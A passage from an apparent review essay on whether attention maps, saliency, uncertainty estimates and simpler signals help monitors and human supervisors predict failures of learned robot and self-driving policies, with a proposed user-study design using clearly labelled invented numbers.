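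The alarms would also be mostly false if failures were rare. In 1,000 episodes with 100 failures, about 13 alarms would be correct and 45 would be false. Li and colleagues' p-value is compatible with an alarm this poor and with a much better one. To tell which it is, readers would need to know the full overlap between the two groups, or just the number of correct and false alarms at a fixed threshold.

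Lead time is also uncertain. Li and colleagues plot attention against the fraction of the episode completed, which a supervisor can't know during a live run. Simulated episodes usually end when the robot succeeds, while failed ones continue until a time limit, so the middle of a failed episode may come after the robot has dropped the carrot. In that case, the failure could have caused the extra irrelevant attention by leaving the policy with a scene that was rare in its training data. To check, a designer could line up the failed episodes by the first wrong movement and see whether attention changed before it.

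Darwish and colleagues' monitor comes closer to a real alarm, since it caught most failed runs and stopped few successful ones. But the detection rate alone doesn't show how much time was left before the failure. The monitor's three-second wait may be acceptable when a robot reaches slowly for the wrong bowl, but not when a cup is slipping from its gripper.

### An attention alarm for simulated cars

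*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) measured detection at fixed times before failures, where a failure meant the car left the road. The car drove in a simulator at a constant 30 miles per hour. Its network, DAVE-2, had learned by behaviour cloning to turn a camera image into a steering angle.

ThirdEye uses a saliency map based on gradients, which shows how much the steering angle would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradients can vary sharply between nearly identical images, so the method adds random noise to 20 copies of the image and averages their maps. It then reduces the result to a single score. Stocco and colleagues tried three scores:

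- the average brightness of the map;
- the average change in brightness since the previous frame;
- the reconstruction error, which is how badly a second network, trained on maps from normal driving, rebuilds the current map from a compressed version.

An alarm sounds when the highest score within a one-second window exceeds a threshold, set so that about 5% of windows in normal driving would trigger a false alarm.

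Only the reconstruction error clearly depends on where the attention falls. The average brightness is the same whether the bright area is on the road or in the sky. The formula for the change score is

change = (1/N) × Σₚ (hₜ(p) − hₜ₋₁(p))

where hₜ(p) is the brightness of pixel p at time t and N is the number of values in the map. As written, it adds increases and subtracts decreases, so attention that moves from the road to the sky at the same total brightness gives a score of zero. ThirdEye therefore tests whether unusual maps precede failures, which is a broader idea than attention falling in the wrong place.

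The tests covered 71 laps. In 51 of them, an intact network drove in conditions missing from its training, such as rain, fog, snow or darkness. In the other 20, the weather was sunny but the researchers had damaged the network, for example by training it on wrongly labelled data. About two-thirds of the 349 failures occurred with damaged networks. For comparison, the researchers ran SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies the reconstruction idea directly to camera images and does not use the driving network.

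| One-second window ending about | Change score: failures caught / alarms correct | Reconstruction error: failures caught / alarms correct | SelfOracle: failures caught / alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second before | 100% / 45% | 95% / 44% | 96% / 35% |
| 2 seconds before | 99% / 44% | 95% / 43% | 87% / 31% |
| 3 seconds before | 98% / 44% | 96% / 44% | 75% / 27% |

ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures three seconds ahead, or about 40 metres of driving, but more than half of its alarms were false. In the laps with the most extreme weather and lighting, only about 30% of the change score's alarms were correct. The 5% limit applies only to normal driving. The paper is inconsistent about where the false alarms come from. Its description of the metrics refers to normal drives, while its results section attributes the low precision to measurement in abnormal conditions.

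The lead time is also hard to interpret. The change score caught nearly as many failures three seconds ahead as one second ahead, although one would expect prediction to get harder further from the failure. Stocco and colleagues suggest that damaged networks have fairly high uncertainty all the time. If so, the alarm may have been sounding for much of the lap. A constant alarm would catch every failure at any lead time, but it wouldn't help a supervisor decide when to take over. It would help to know how often the alarm sounded in parts of the same lap where no failure followed.

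The comparison with SelfOracle is more encouraging. With damaged networks, ThirdEye's change score caught all failures three seconds ahead, while SelfOracle caught 54%. This makes sense because SelfOracle checks the camera image, which looks normal until the car starts to leave the road. The saliency map comes from the faulty network, so it can change before then.

#### The comparison with uncertainty

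*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested ThirdEye against two ways of measuring a network's uncertainty, and ThirdEye did worse. Two of ThirdEye's creators took part in this later study. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that learn the same task from different random starting values. The more their proposed steering angles differ, the higher the uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar range of answers from one network by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off.

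The comparison used the same simulator and 265 failures. Each monitor was set to the threshold at which it performed best overall. The table shows the average of the results for one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% |
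| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |
| ThirdEye, change score | 88% | 24% |

When predicting failures three seconds ahead, ThirdEye caught almost as many as the large ensemble (82% against 84%), but only 24% of its alarms were correct, compared with 89% of the ensemble's.

In the original study, 44% of ThirdEye's alarms had been correct. One possible reason for the drop is that Grewal and colleagues calculated the windows from each recording's actual frame rate, whereas the earlier work assumed 15 frames per window. A reported lead time or false-alarm rate can depend a good deal on how researchers divide the recordings into windows.

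ThirdEye was also about 105 times slower than the ensembles, which took 2.5 milliseconds per image with five networks and 17.7 with 50. It spent most of its time computing the saliency map. Reading attention weights that a VLA model has already calculated would avoid this step.

Ensembles may be less practical for robots. One copy of DAVE-2 is 4.7 megabytes, so 50 copies fit easily in a computer's memory. UniVLA has 9 billion parameters, and training and running even five copies would require a lot of computing power. If a policy starts from random noise, as π0.5 does, the designer can instead compute several action sequences for the same image and measure how much they differ. This takes less computing power than an ensemble, but it would miss mistakes that the policy makes consistently, because all the sequences come from the same trained weights.

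### Sharp attention and wrong answers

Research on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, gives the clearest evidence against reading attention as a sign of reliability. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the common belief that a model is more trustworthy when its attention is sharply focused, in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*. They used LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

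They measured the shape of attention in two ways. The spatial entropy is

H = −Σₛ mₛ × ln(mₛ)

where mₛ is the share of attention on patch s. It is 0 when all attention is on one patch and grows as attention spreads out. The other measure takes the most strongly attended patches and counts the separate clusters they form, minus one. A map with a single bright area therefore scores 0.

Across 3,090 questions, the correlation with a correct answer was 0.001 for the number of clusters and −0.012 for entropy. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly −0.05 to 0.04 at the widest, make a useful relationship unlikely. A classifier trained on 11 attention features and the correct labels reached only 52–55% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

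Yet hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so the models needed those patches. The two results are compatible because attention brings information about a chair into the later layers, and those layers can still interpret it wrongly. An attention map can therefore pass a test of faithfulness, such as covering the bright patches or blocking attention, and still be useless as a warning.

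*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, a companion paper by Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), gives individual examples of this. In 15% of wrong answers, attention was focused on the relevant objects. One model attended only to a chair and answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair. Another, shown a picture of a dog with a red collar, had very focused attention but answered that the dog had no collar. In 22% of correct answers, attention was scattered, with an entropy above 4.5, the value for attention spread evenly over about 90 patches. This often happened with questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. The two papers share most of their authors and much of their data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

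#### Better signals than attention

Other signals predicted failures much better than the shape of attention did. Monitors are usually compared by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher risk score to a random failure than to a random success. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On questions about whether an object is in the picture, the shape of attention scored 0.50 for all three models. A simple classifier that used the models' hidden states (the lists of numbers passed between layers) scored 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. Asking the same question ten times and measuring how often the answers agreed scored 0.78 to 0.81, but took ten times the computation.

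Attention did carry some information, however. A larger classifier using LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers scored 0.725. The companion paper lists this next to a score of 0.620 for a simple classifier on the last hidden state, so the advantage of hidden states must depend on the layer and the test. Attention may well contain useful patterns that a person can't see in a single heatmap, which would support an automatic monitor more than a display.

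#### Whether this applies to robots

There are good reasons to expect similar failures in VLA models, because they are built on vision-language models, as SpatialVLA is on a successor to PaliGemma. A robot can also attend to the right object but misjudge how to grasp it, just as the model attended to the chair but misjudged whether it was there.

Mann and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict Li and colleagues', because Mann's group mainly tested whether attention was sharp, not whether it was in the expected place. Sharp attention on the wrong object counts as good by both of their measures, but a departure alarm should catch it. Li and colleagues' measure does depend on location, at least relative to the instruction, and it differed between failed and successful robot episodes.

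A robot makes hundreds of small movements during a task, and its attention should shift from the bowl to the plate as the task progresses. A monitor can check whether this shift happens at the right point, which isn't possible when a model gives a single answer about a photograph. If a mistake comes early, the robot may also have time to recover, or a supervisor may have time to step in.

The results are therefore strong evidence against using sharpness as an alarm for robots, but only weak evidence against comparing attention with a reference for each phase of the task. They also suggest that a monitor relying on attention alone will miss many robot failures.

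### What an attention monitor has to beat

Even a monitor that predicts failures well may be unnecessary if simpler signals predict them better. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this on two driving systems in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. LaneSegNet maps the lanes around a car, and VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds. For each system, they trained one monitor on the network's internal features, one on ordinary information from outside the network, and one on both.

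The ordinary information was the set of drawn lanes for LaneSegNet, and the car's own motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path for VAD. LaneSegNet counted as failing when its lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. The main failure for VAD was a path that differed from an expert driver's by more than two metres on average.

| Information available to the monitor (AUROC) | LaneSegNet: inaccurate lanes | VAD: path far from the expert's | VAD: path touches the road boundary |
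|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.780 | 0.868 | 0.780 |
| Ordinary information | 0.825 | 0.924 | 0.818 |
| Both | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.802 |

The internal features predicted failures fairly well, but the ordinary information predicted them better. Adding the internal features to the ordinary information brought no statistically clear improvement, so what they revealed about failures was apparently already available from outside the network.

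The test may favour the planned path, because the path helps define the failure. Advani and colleagues therefore included failures that depend on information the ordinary monitor had no access to, such as where the road ends. The ordinary monitor still did better than the internal features on contact with the road boundary. The two were about equal on passing within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, another failure of this kind, with scores of 0.703 for ordinary information and 0.705 for internal features.

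The internal features would have looked valuable if they had been compared only with a weaker monitor. When a failure meant either a path far from the expert's or a new collision, the internal features scored 0.844. A monitor using the car's motion and command scored 0.753, and one using the planned path and command scored 0.815. The ordinary monitor, with motion, command and path together, scored 0.900. ThirdEye's advantage over SelfOracle may have a similar explanation, since SelfOracle saw only camera images and not the steering angles.

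A monitor can also score well by recognizing difficult situations. VAD's planned direction was wrong far more often in turns than on straight roads, so a monitor given only the driving command scored 0.795 on this failure. Within sharp turns, all the monitors scored close to chance. A robot monitor could similarly get a good score by learning that grasping fails more often than reaching. A supervisor already knows that and needs to know which grasp will fail, so a designer should also report results for each phase separately.

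The audit shows how to run the comparison, but it doesn't settle the question for attention maps. Its internal features were different from attention weights, and several were averaged over large areas of the image, which removes much of the location information that a map preserves. VAD's paths came from recorded drives and were never used to drive a real car. A robot arm also makes different mistakes from a car that drifts out of its lane.

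A robot's ordinary monitor should receive the joint positions, the gripper opening, the planned movements and the time spent in the current phase. If the policy can produce several action sequences for the same image, the monitor should also receive a measure of how much they differ. The designer then adds the attention score and tests the monitor with and without it on the same new runs. The thresholds should allow both versions the same number of false alarms, and an alarm should count only if it leaves enough time to intervene.

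In an example with invented numbers, 40 of 240 test runs fail. Each monitor is allowed up to 10 false alarms in the 200 successful runs, and an alarm counts only if it comes at least two seconds before the failure.

| Monitor (invented numbers) | Failures caught, case A | Failures caught, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Attention only | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
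| Both | 29 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Attention alone catches 60% of failures in both cases, so this rate can't show whether adding it to the ordinary monitor helps. In case A, it mostly catches failures that the ordinary monitor also catches. The combined monitor might catch three failures that the ordinary monitor misses and miss two that it catches, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In case B, those counts might be nine and one. A split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if attention added nothing, so the designer would have good reason to include it.

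## Testing whether the map helps people

An automated monitor can use attention scores without anyone looking at a map, but the 2021 drone proposal relied on a person, who may misread the map, ignore it or trust it too much. Researchers could test whether the map helps by showing some supervisors a learned robot policy's attention map, showing others only the robot and its camera view, and comparing how well the two groups anticipate failures. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

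The *Mirror Eyes* study comes closest to testing whether the map helps people, but Krüger and colleagues programmed their robot's gaze. *An Attention Transfer Model for Human-Assisted Failure Avoidance in Robot Manipulations* (2020) used a realistic supervision task, in which people watched a robot arm and called out when it did something abnormal. The researchers used these warnings to train a model that guides the robot's attention, so the information went from the person to the robot. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from video games, image classifiers, robots with programmed cues and a driving simulator.

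### Spotting a planted flaw

The best result for attention maps comes from Greydanus and colleagues, who made saliency maps by blurring parts of game frames. To test whether the maps could expose a network that plays well for the wrong reason, they trained networks to copy a strong expert network and added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most probable move. These networks could choose good moves from the hints alone. They trained control networks the same way but with random values in those pixels, so the controls had to use the game itself. All the networks scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

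Thirty-one students then watched videos of one network of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students said which network had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Plain video | Same video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| The sound network | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18) |
| The network that relied on hints | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
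| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

Everyone saw the plain videos first, so part of the gain could come from watching each network a second time. Seeing the overlay may also have made students think their first answer was wrong. A comparison group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much these effects mattered.

The flaw was also unusually easy to see, because nothing at the top of a Breakout frame should affect the next move. A bright spot there looks suspicious even to a beginner, and students wrote that the network was attending to "the green dots". A robot policy is more likely to rely on something that looks reasonable, such as the edge of a table or the usual position of a cup.

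Noticing the flaw didn't always lead to the right judgement. With the maps, 21 students said that the flawed network mainly used the hint pixels, but only 18 chose the sound network as more robust, so at least three noticed the flaw and still didn't choose the sound network.

The students had the length of the videos to compare two networks, and they didn't have to predict a failure. Their task was similar to that of a developer choosing a policy before anyone uses it. But a supervisor watches one policy, often one that usually works, and has to decide when to stop it.

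### Predicting the next move

Maps have helped people much less with predicting what a network will do, a task closer to supervision. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) made saliency maps for a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Their method covers one object at a time with the background colour and measures how much this changes the score the network expects from its chosen move. The map shades each object according to how much its presence raises or lowers that score.

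Forty people watched short clips that stopped just before an important move and predicted which way Pac-Man would go. After each clip, half of them saw three screenshots of its last moments, and the other half saw three object saliency maps. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The results are compatible with the maps doing anything from raising accuracy by about nine percentage points to lowering it by about six.

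The averages combine clips with very different results. In one clip, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards ordinary pellets. Of the people shown screenshots, 75% predicted a left turn, and almost all of them mentioned the cherry. With maps, 60% correctly predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down. The map was useful here because the network's priorities differed from a person's. In another clip, the screenshot group did significantly better. The maps left out the walls and didn't clearly identify the objects, so people who saw them lacked some useful information. A supervisor would have the map as well as the camera view, a combination that Iyer and colleagues did not test.

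In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether an image classifier would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples and the classifier's answers to them. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each example. Those with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14.

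The participants never saw a map for the photograph they were judging. They had to work out rules from the examples and apply them to a new image, which is harder than reading the map of the current frame. Their low score is therefore only weak evidence against showing supervisors a live map, but it suggests that people who have studied a policy's maps in training may still be poor at predicting its behaviour in a new scene.

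#### Expecting too much of the network

Participants were worst at predicting the classifier's mistakes. They were right for 79.4% of the animals it detected correctly, but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of the animals it missed. Guessing would have given 50%. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the two kinds of mistake, 49.2% and 43.8%, also below 50%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to compare kinds of outcome.

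Participants expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. This suggests overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its performance justifies. The researchers had picked many photographs that the classifier got wrong, which makes the gap look larger than it would in ordinary use. But half of the examples shown to participants were also mistakes, so they had reason to expect frequent errors. These figures combine people with and without maps, so they don't show that maps caused the overestimate. The maps also made no significant difference to participants' confidence in their own predictions.

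The maps did change the kind of explanation people gave. When asked what the classifier was sensitive to, people with maps mostly named things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline. These made up 83.9% of the features they mentioned, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. People with maps less often mentioned general properties such as lighting or contrast, which don't belong to any one part of an image. A supervisor who concentrates on a robot's map could similarly overlook poor lighting in the camera image.

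Maps were also uninformative when the classifier had missed an animal, because they usually highlighted very little. A person would have to notice that something was absent from the map, which is harder than noticing a bright spot in the wrong place. The same problem arises when a robot fails to respond to a glass in its path.

### Later studies of game-playing networks

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined saliency maps with short video summaries of networks playing Pac-Man. Participants compared the performance of different networks and described their strategies. Participants who saw moments in which the network's choice mattered did significantly better than those who saw typical moments. Adding raw heatmaps to the videos did not significantly improve participants' performance in most cases, though some evidence suggested that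 the maps helped them recognize what information a network used. These results suggest that people training to supervise robots should see important moments, such as grasps, near misses and recoveries, with or without a map.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared saliency maps with bars that show how much of each kind of reward a network expects from a move. Four groups of people saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. According to Huber and colleagues' review, the maps did not clearly help people predict moves. Maps alone helped people only marginally in describing how the network worked (p = 0.086), while the groups with reward bars did significantly better.

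The saliency maps and reward bars seemed to reveal different things. Of the 15 people who noticed that the network changed its behaviour when it was about to die, ten had seen saliency maps. This is only weak evidence that the maps helped, because two of the four groups had them, so about half would be expected by chance if the groups were equally large. The result is clearer for the reward bars, which all eight people who noticed a flaw in the network's reward estimates had seen.

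These results led some researchers to try alternatives to saliency maps. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the saliency maps in Huber and colleagues' approach with a breakdown of expected reward. This isn't possible for robot policies trained only on demonstrations, because they have no reward estimates to display.

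### Robot eyes and arrows

In studies of live cues, people have to respond quickly, so these studies are more relevant to a warning signal. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) ran the same experiment twice, with 42 people each time. Participants faced an industrial robot arm that would move to one of six coloured squares. A screen on the robot showed a pair of eyes, an arrow or nothing, with 14 people in each group. The eyes or arrow pointed to the target square, starting one second before the arm moved.

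Participants selected the expected square on a tablet as quickly as they could. They then had to memorize and find a set of shapes in the remaining time, so predicting quickly gave them longer to do this. In two of the 38 trials, the cue pointed to the wrong square. Each cell of the table gives the results for the first and second study.

| Average result (study 1 / study 2) | Eyes | Arrows | No cue |
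|---|---|---|---|
| Time to choose the correct square | 3.7 s / 3.6 s | 4.1 s / 3.8 s | 4.4 s / 4.1 s |
| Trust before the wrong cues (1–5) | 3.8 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 4.0 | 3.8 / 3.6 |
| Trust after the block with wrong cues | 2.4 / 2.5 | 3.2 / 3.1 | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Trust after another 12 correct trials | 3.4 / 3.4 | 3.9 / 3.9 | 4.0 / 3.6 |
| Workload (0–100) | 63 / 57 | 59 / 59 | 55 / 67 |

Over the whole experiment, people who were shown eyes on the screen chose about 0.6 seconds sooner than people without a cue. The gain was largest just before the wrong cues, at 0.9 seconds in the first study and 0.7 in the second. The evidence that arrows sped up choices was weaker. Choosing faster didn't clearly reduce accuracy, although in the first study the eyes group got 88% of its selections right, compared with 95% in the other groups.

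Two wrong cues removed the speed advantage for the rest of that block. People in the cue groups slowed down and looked longer at the arm, apparently waiting for its movement to confirm the target. Their trust fell sharply, then recovered over the next 12 trials, but the speed advantage only partly recovered.

The wrong cues resemble a bright spot on an attention map over an object that the robot isn't going to touch. They appeared in about one trial in 20 in this experiment. Such misleading spots may be far more common with a VLA model, because a policy can attend briefly to many objects without any harm. Supervisors might soon stop using such a map, which would protect them from its errors but also make them miss the times it was right.

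Distrust also depends on people noticing the errors. In the first study, 25 of the 28 people who saw cues reported the mismatch, and in the second, 22 did. Many people had missed similar errors in the group's earlier experiment, *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*. There, the eyes drew people's gaze to the target sooner, but people didn't predict the target any faster. Nobody had told them that the cues predicted the robot's movement, and many said they hadn't used the cues.

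For the 2026 studies, the researchers explained and demonstrated the cues before the task. They also changed the cues. The earlier eyes had pointed to the exact position of each target, and some people couldn't tell near squares from far ones. The new eyes and arrows exaggerated the difference between near and far, moved straight to the target and stayed there until the arm reached it.

An attention map doesn't have these advantages, because nobody designed the policy's attention to communicate with people. The attention may be spread over several objects or change with each new sequence of actions. Replacing the map with an arrow pointing at the object with the most attention would make it easier to read, but would hide cases where attention is almost evenly divided between two objects. Exaggerating the direction, as Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch did, works only if the correct target is already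 known.

Their participants also predicted where the robot would go, not whether it would fail. Knowing the destination early helps a supervisor when the robot is about to choose the wrong object, but not when it is about to drop the right one.

### Silent failures in a driving simulator

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied something closer to a supervisor's job. Forty-eight people sat in a simulator in which the car drove itself, and had to take over when it failed to react to a hazard. No alarm sounded. Overlays on the road ahead gave some drivers information about the system, with 12 drivers in each of four groups:

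- coloured boxes around the objects that the system had detected;
- a green line showing the planned path for the next three to five seconds;
- both boxes and line;
- no overlay.

Each driver met six failures, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. In each one, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran into the hazard, or both. A missing box resembles the failures of looking that Guo and colleagues found in Atari games. If the box is there but the path runs into the hazard, the system has failed in deciding. A planned path could reveal a failure of deciding that an attention map would not show.

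Drivers took over successfully in about 85% of the events. None of the overlays had a significant direct effect on success or on how early drivers took over. But the study could easily have missed a real benefit, because it had only 12 drivers per group and, by the researchers' calculation, a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the overlays. Lighting and visibility did matter. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds earlier for visible hazards than for hidden ones.

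A further analysis found an indirect effect. Drivers with overlays reported greater awareness of the situation, and drivers who reported greater awareness were more likely to take over successfully. But drivers answered the questionnaire after each event, when they already knew how they had done, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may feel more aware because of that success. The result is therefore consistent with a benefit from the overlays but doesn't establish one.

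Trust was about 16 points higher with the planned path shown, and 21 points higher with both overlays, than with none, on a scale where the average rating was 46. Yet the system failed six times during the drive, and the displayed path sometimes led straight into a hazard. Higher trust without clearly better takeovers is a warning sign of overtrust, though the study doesn't show that trust made anyone react late. The boxes alone raised reported awareness without significantly raising trust.

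Drivers who saw both overlays reported less awareness than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because they had to divide their attention between the two. Wang and colleagues also recorded takeovers when nothing was wrong, but left these out of their statistical models. Without a count of false alarms for each overlay, it is hard to judge how useful the overlays were.

As with the robot eyes, the researchers controlled what the display showed. They staged the failures and drew overlays to match, so a missing box always meant a missed hazard. An attention map from a real policy would be less reliable.

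### The cost of another display

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch's two studies of robot eyes had opposite results for workload. In the first, people whose robot had eyes reported the highest workload, and people whose robot gave no cues reported the lowest. In the second, the order was reversed. Differences between small groups may explain this, so the two studies can't settle whether a simple cue makes the work easier. An attention map contains more detail than a pair of eyes and could well take more effort to read.

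Supervisors who have other work to do may prefer a display that needs only occasional attention. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a robot while classifying objects, and had difficulty dividing their attention between the two tasks. One system had learned when to alert them, another sent alerts according to a fixed threshold, and a third sent none. Participants reported significantly lower workload with the learned alerts than with either alternative. They found the learned alerts most useful when the other task had distracted them from the robot.

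Bahodi and colleagues varied the number of robots that a person monitored and whether the interface displayed warnings. The difficulty of the task affected how willing people were to let the robots act on their own. People were also more likely to look at a problem when there was an explicit warning. An attention map gives no such warning, so it can help only if the supervisor happens to be looking at it during the few seconds when it differs from normal.

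### A design for the missing experiment

An experiment with robots should start with recorded runs, so that every participant sees the same failures. The policy and its map should already have passed a faithfulness test, such as the covering test. Otherwise, a bad map could cause a disappointing result, and we would learn little about whether people can use a good one.

#### Three groups

Researchers would assign participants at random to one of three groups, all of which see the ordinary camera view. Next to it, the groups see:

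- **No map:** a second copy of the camera view, so that the screen is equally full.
- **True map:** the policy's attention in the current run.
- **Borrowed map:** attention from another run of the same task.

An extra display can change behaviour even if it contains no useful information. It may make people watch more carefully, press the stop button more readily or trust the robot more. The borrowed map controls for these effects. If the true map is no better than the borrowed one, people are not benefiting from what it shows about the current run.

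A map borrowed from another run has to look plausible. If researchers copied the heatmap directly, its bright spots might fall on an empty table because the objects had moved. They should instead transfer each object's share of attention. If the bowl had 40% of the attention while the robot was reaching for it in the other run, the borrowed map puts 40% on the bowl during the same phase of the current run, wherever the bowl is. The researchers can then shuffle the maps among runs of the same task. Both map groups see the same number of odd-looking maps, but only the true-map group sees them with the runs they came from.

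Each participant should stay in one group. Greydanus and colleagues' fixed order made it hard to separate the effect of the map from practice. Seeing both true and borrowed maps could also make participants distrust the true ones, since two wrong cues were enough to make people distrust the robot eyes. But separate groups require more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 64 people in each, or 192 across all three groups. The robot-eye studies had 14 per group and the driving study 12.

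#### Runs and instructions

A set of 80 runs, each about 20 seconds long, would take just under half an hour to watch:

| Type of run | Number | What the true map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of looking | 8 | Too little attention on the object that matters |
| Failure of deciding | 8 | Normal attention |
| Success with an odd-looking map | 12 | A harmless departure |
| Ordinary success | 52 | Normal attention |

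Researchers should sort the failures by comparing attention before the first wrong movement with attention during the same phase of successful runs, because picking examples that look convincing would bias the test in the map's favour. The failures should also include different kinds of physical mistakes. *An Attention Transfer Model for Human-Assisted Failure Avoidance in Robot Manipulations* used wrong actions, poses, regions and spatial relations, which would be a reasonable starting list.

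One run in five fails in this set. That is probably too many for a policy in regular use, but with fewer failures the session would have to be much longer to give useful results. Krüger and colleagues' robot failed far more often, which makes constant suspicion a good strategy for the person supervising it.

The test needs to include successful runs with odd-looking maps, because without them the map would look like a perfect guide to failures of looking. If people stopped every run with an odd map and no others, they would catch eight of the 16 failures but wrongly stop 12 of the 64 successes, or 19%.

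Before the test, all participants should practise on the same set of runs, which are not used in the test, and learn how each one ended. The map groups should see their type of map during practice and get the same explanation of it. In the test, participants press a button when they think the robot will fail unless someone stops it. The screen then stays blank until the end of the run, so pressing early doesn't shorten the session. Meanwhile, participants sort pictures on a second screen. They earn money for correct stops and correct sorting, and lose some for unnecessary stops.

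#### Hits, false alarms, lead time and workload

A hit is a button press before a failure, and a false alarm is a press during a successful run. Researchers need both, because people can catch more failures simply by pressing more often. A standard measure that combines them is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. A d′ of 0 means that people can't tell failures from successes, and higher values mean that they can do so better. Here is one possible outcome, with invented numbers:

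| Group (invented numbers) | Failures of looking caught | Failures of deciding caught | All failures caught | Successes stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| True map | 80% | 40% | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| Borrowed map | 60% | 60% | 60% | 18% | 1.17 |

People have the same overall hit rate with the true map as with the borrowed one, but with the borrowed map they stop successful runs more often, and their d′ is lower than with no map. The true map improves their judgement, with a large gain for failures of looking.

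The drop from 50% to 40% for failures of deciding would be evidence of overtrust. In those runs the map looks normal, and it may reassure people who would otherwise have noticed that the gripper was badly placed. This measure is better than a trust questionnaire because it shows whether trust causes missed failures. The drop also means that the map's value depends on how common each kind of failure is. With these numbers, people would catch fewer failures overall with the map than without it if more than three-quarters of failures were failures of deciding.

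Averaging lead time over only the failures participants catch can mislead, because a map that helps them catch difficult failures at the last moment would lower the average while improving safety. A better measure is the share of all failures that participants catch at least one, two or three seconds in advance. People who can't see the maps or the participants' responses should mark the moment of failure in each recording.

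To measure workload, researchers can count how many pictures participants sort correctly and give them a short questionnaire. The picture count matters more because questionnaire results for robot eyes disagreed between two nearly identical studies. If people with the true map catch more failures but sort far fewer pictures, the map may suit someone who watches one robot full-time but be impractical for someone who watches several. A fourth group with a simple alarm and no map would show whether supervisors need to see the map.

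If the true map helps with recordings, the next step is to test it with a live robot. Stopping a live robot changes what happens next, and the supervisor has to judge whether the robot would have recovered by itself.

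## Deciding what to do when the map looks wrong

A supervisor has to respond to an odd-looking map before anyone knows how the run will end. They can't decide from the map alone, because policies sometimes succeed with strange attention and fail with normal attention.

### Four combinations of attention and behaviour

| | Sound behaviour | Failing behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected attention** | A Space Invaders network attends to an alien, then shoots it | Pong networks attend to the ball and both paddles, but can't play once the opponent's paddle is invisible |
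| **Unexpected attention** | A Pong network ignores the approaching ball and wins over 95% of games | A robot told to pick up a bowl attends mainly to a cabinet handle |

Greydanus and colleagues could not tell from ordinary video whether their Space Invaders network was aiming or just spraying shots at dense groups of aliens. The saliency maps highlighted a single alien before the network shot it, so the network was aiming. A supervisor does not need to intervene in such a run, but can use it to build the reference map.

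Pani and Yang's example of a robot that attended to a cabinet handle is the kind of case the 2021 drone proposal was meant for. The map gives the supervisor a reason to step in, and stepping in is the right decision.

No map would have warned a supervisor about the Pong networks that Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues tested in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). In the normal game, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they should. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it playing, the networks' scores fell to the level of random play. The built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle has a correlation above 0.99 with the height of the ball. A network can therefore do well by following the paddle instead of the ball. The map correctly marked the paddle as important, but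 it didn't show that the network could not play well without seeing it.

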